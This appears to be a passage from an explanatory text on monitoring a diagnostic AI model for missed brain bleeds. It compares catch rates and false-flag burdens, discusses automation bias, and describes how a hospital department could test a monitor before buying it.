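| Errors in 1,000 scans | Errors caught | Correct results flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 10% | 118 | 18% |
| 10 | 70% | 10% | 106 | 7% |
| 30 | 77% | 36% | 376 | 6% |

The second row shows that the same monitor is less efficient with a better model, because there are fewer errors to find but almost as many false flags. The third row uses the Stanford rates for flagging any disagreement among the networks. At those rates, the monitor catches only two more errors than in the first row but raises more than three times as many flags.

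If each second look takes three minutes, reviewing 118 flags takes about six hours, or 17 minutes for each error found. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how the scans would otherwise be handled. If a radiologist reads every scan promptly, he or she would have caught many of the 21 errors anyway, especially the obvious ones. The department might then reserve second looks for flagged scans on which both the radiologist and the model found no bleed.

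If the software sets the order of the queue, the department could move flagged "no bleed" scans toward the front. This adds little work because a radiologist would read them anyway, and a patient with an obvious missed bleed would no longer wait behind everyone else. If the software clears scans on its own, a doctor should read all 118 flagged scans before the results go out, although the nine errors without a flag would still go out unread.

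Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would always read flagged scans correctly. The experiments on automation bias make that doubtful, so doctors should read each scan before they see the flag. The department could also record the outcome of each flag and change the monitor's threshold if nearly all the flags are false.

An overall catch rate of 70% doesn't show which errors the monitor catches. If three of the 30 errors are confident misses of obvious bleeds, a monitor based on the model's own confidence could catch 21 errors but none of those three. A monitor made of separately trained networks might catch all three, unless those networks miss the same bleeds. Before buying a monitor, a department can test it by running it and the model on scans with obvious bleeds that nearly every radiologist finds, then counting how many of the model's misses the monitor flags. If the model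 misses none of these bleeds, the department can't judge the monitor from the test and needs a larger set of scans.
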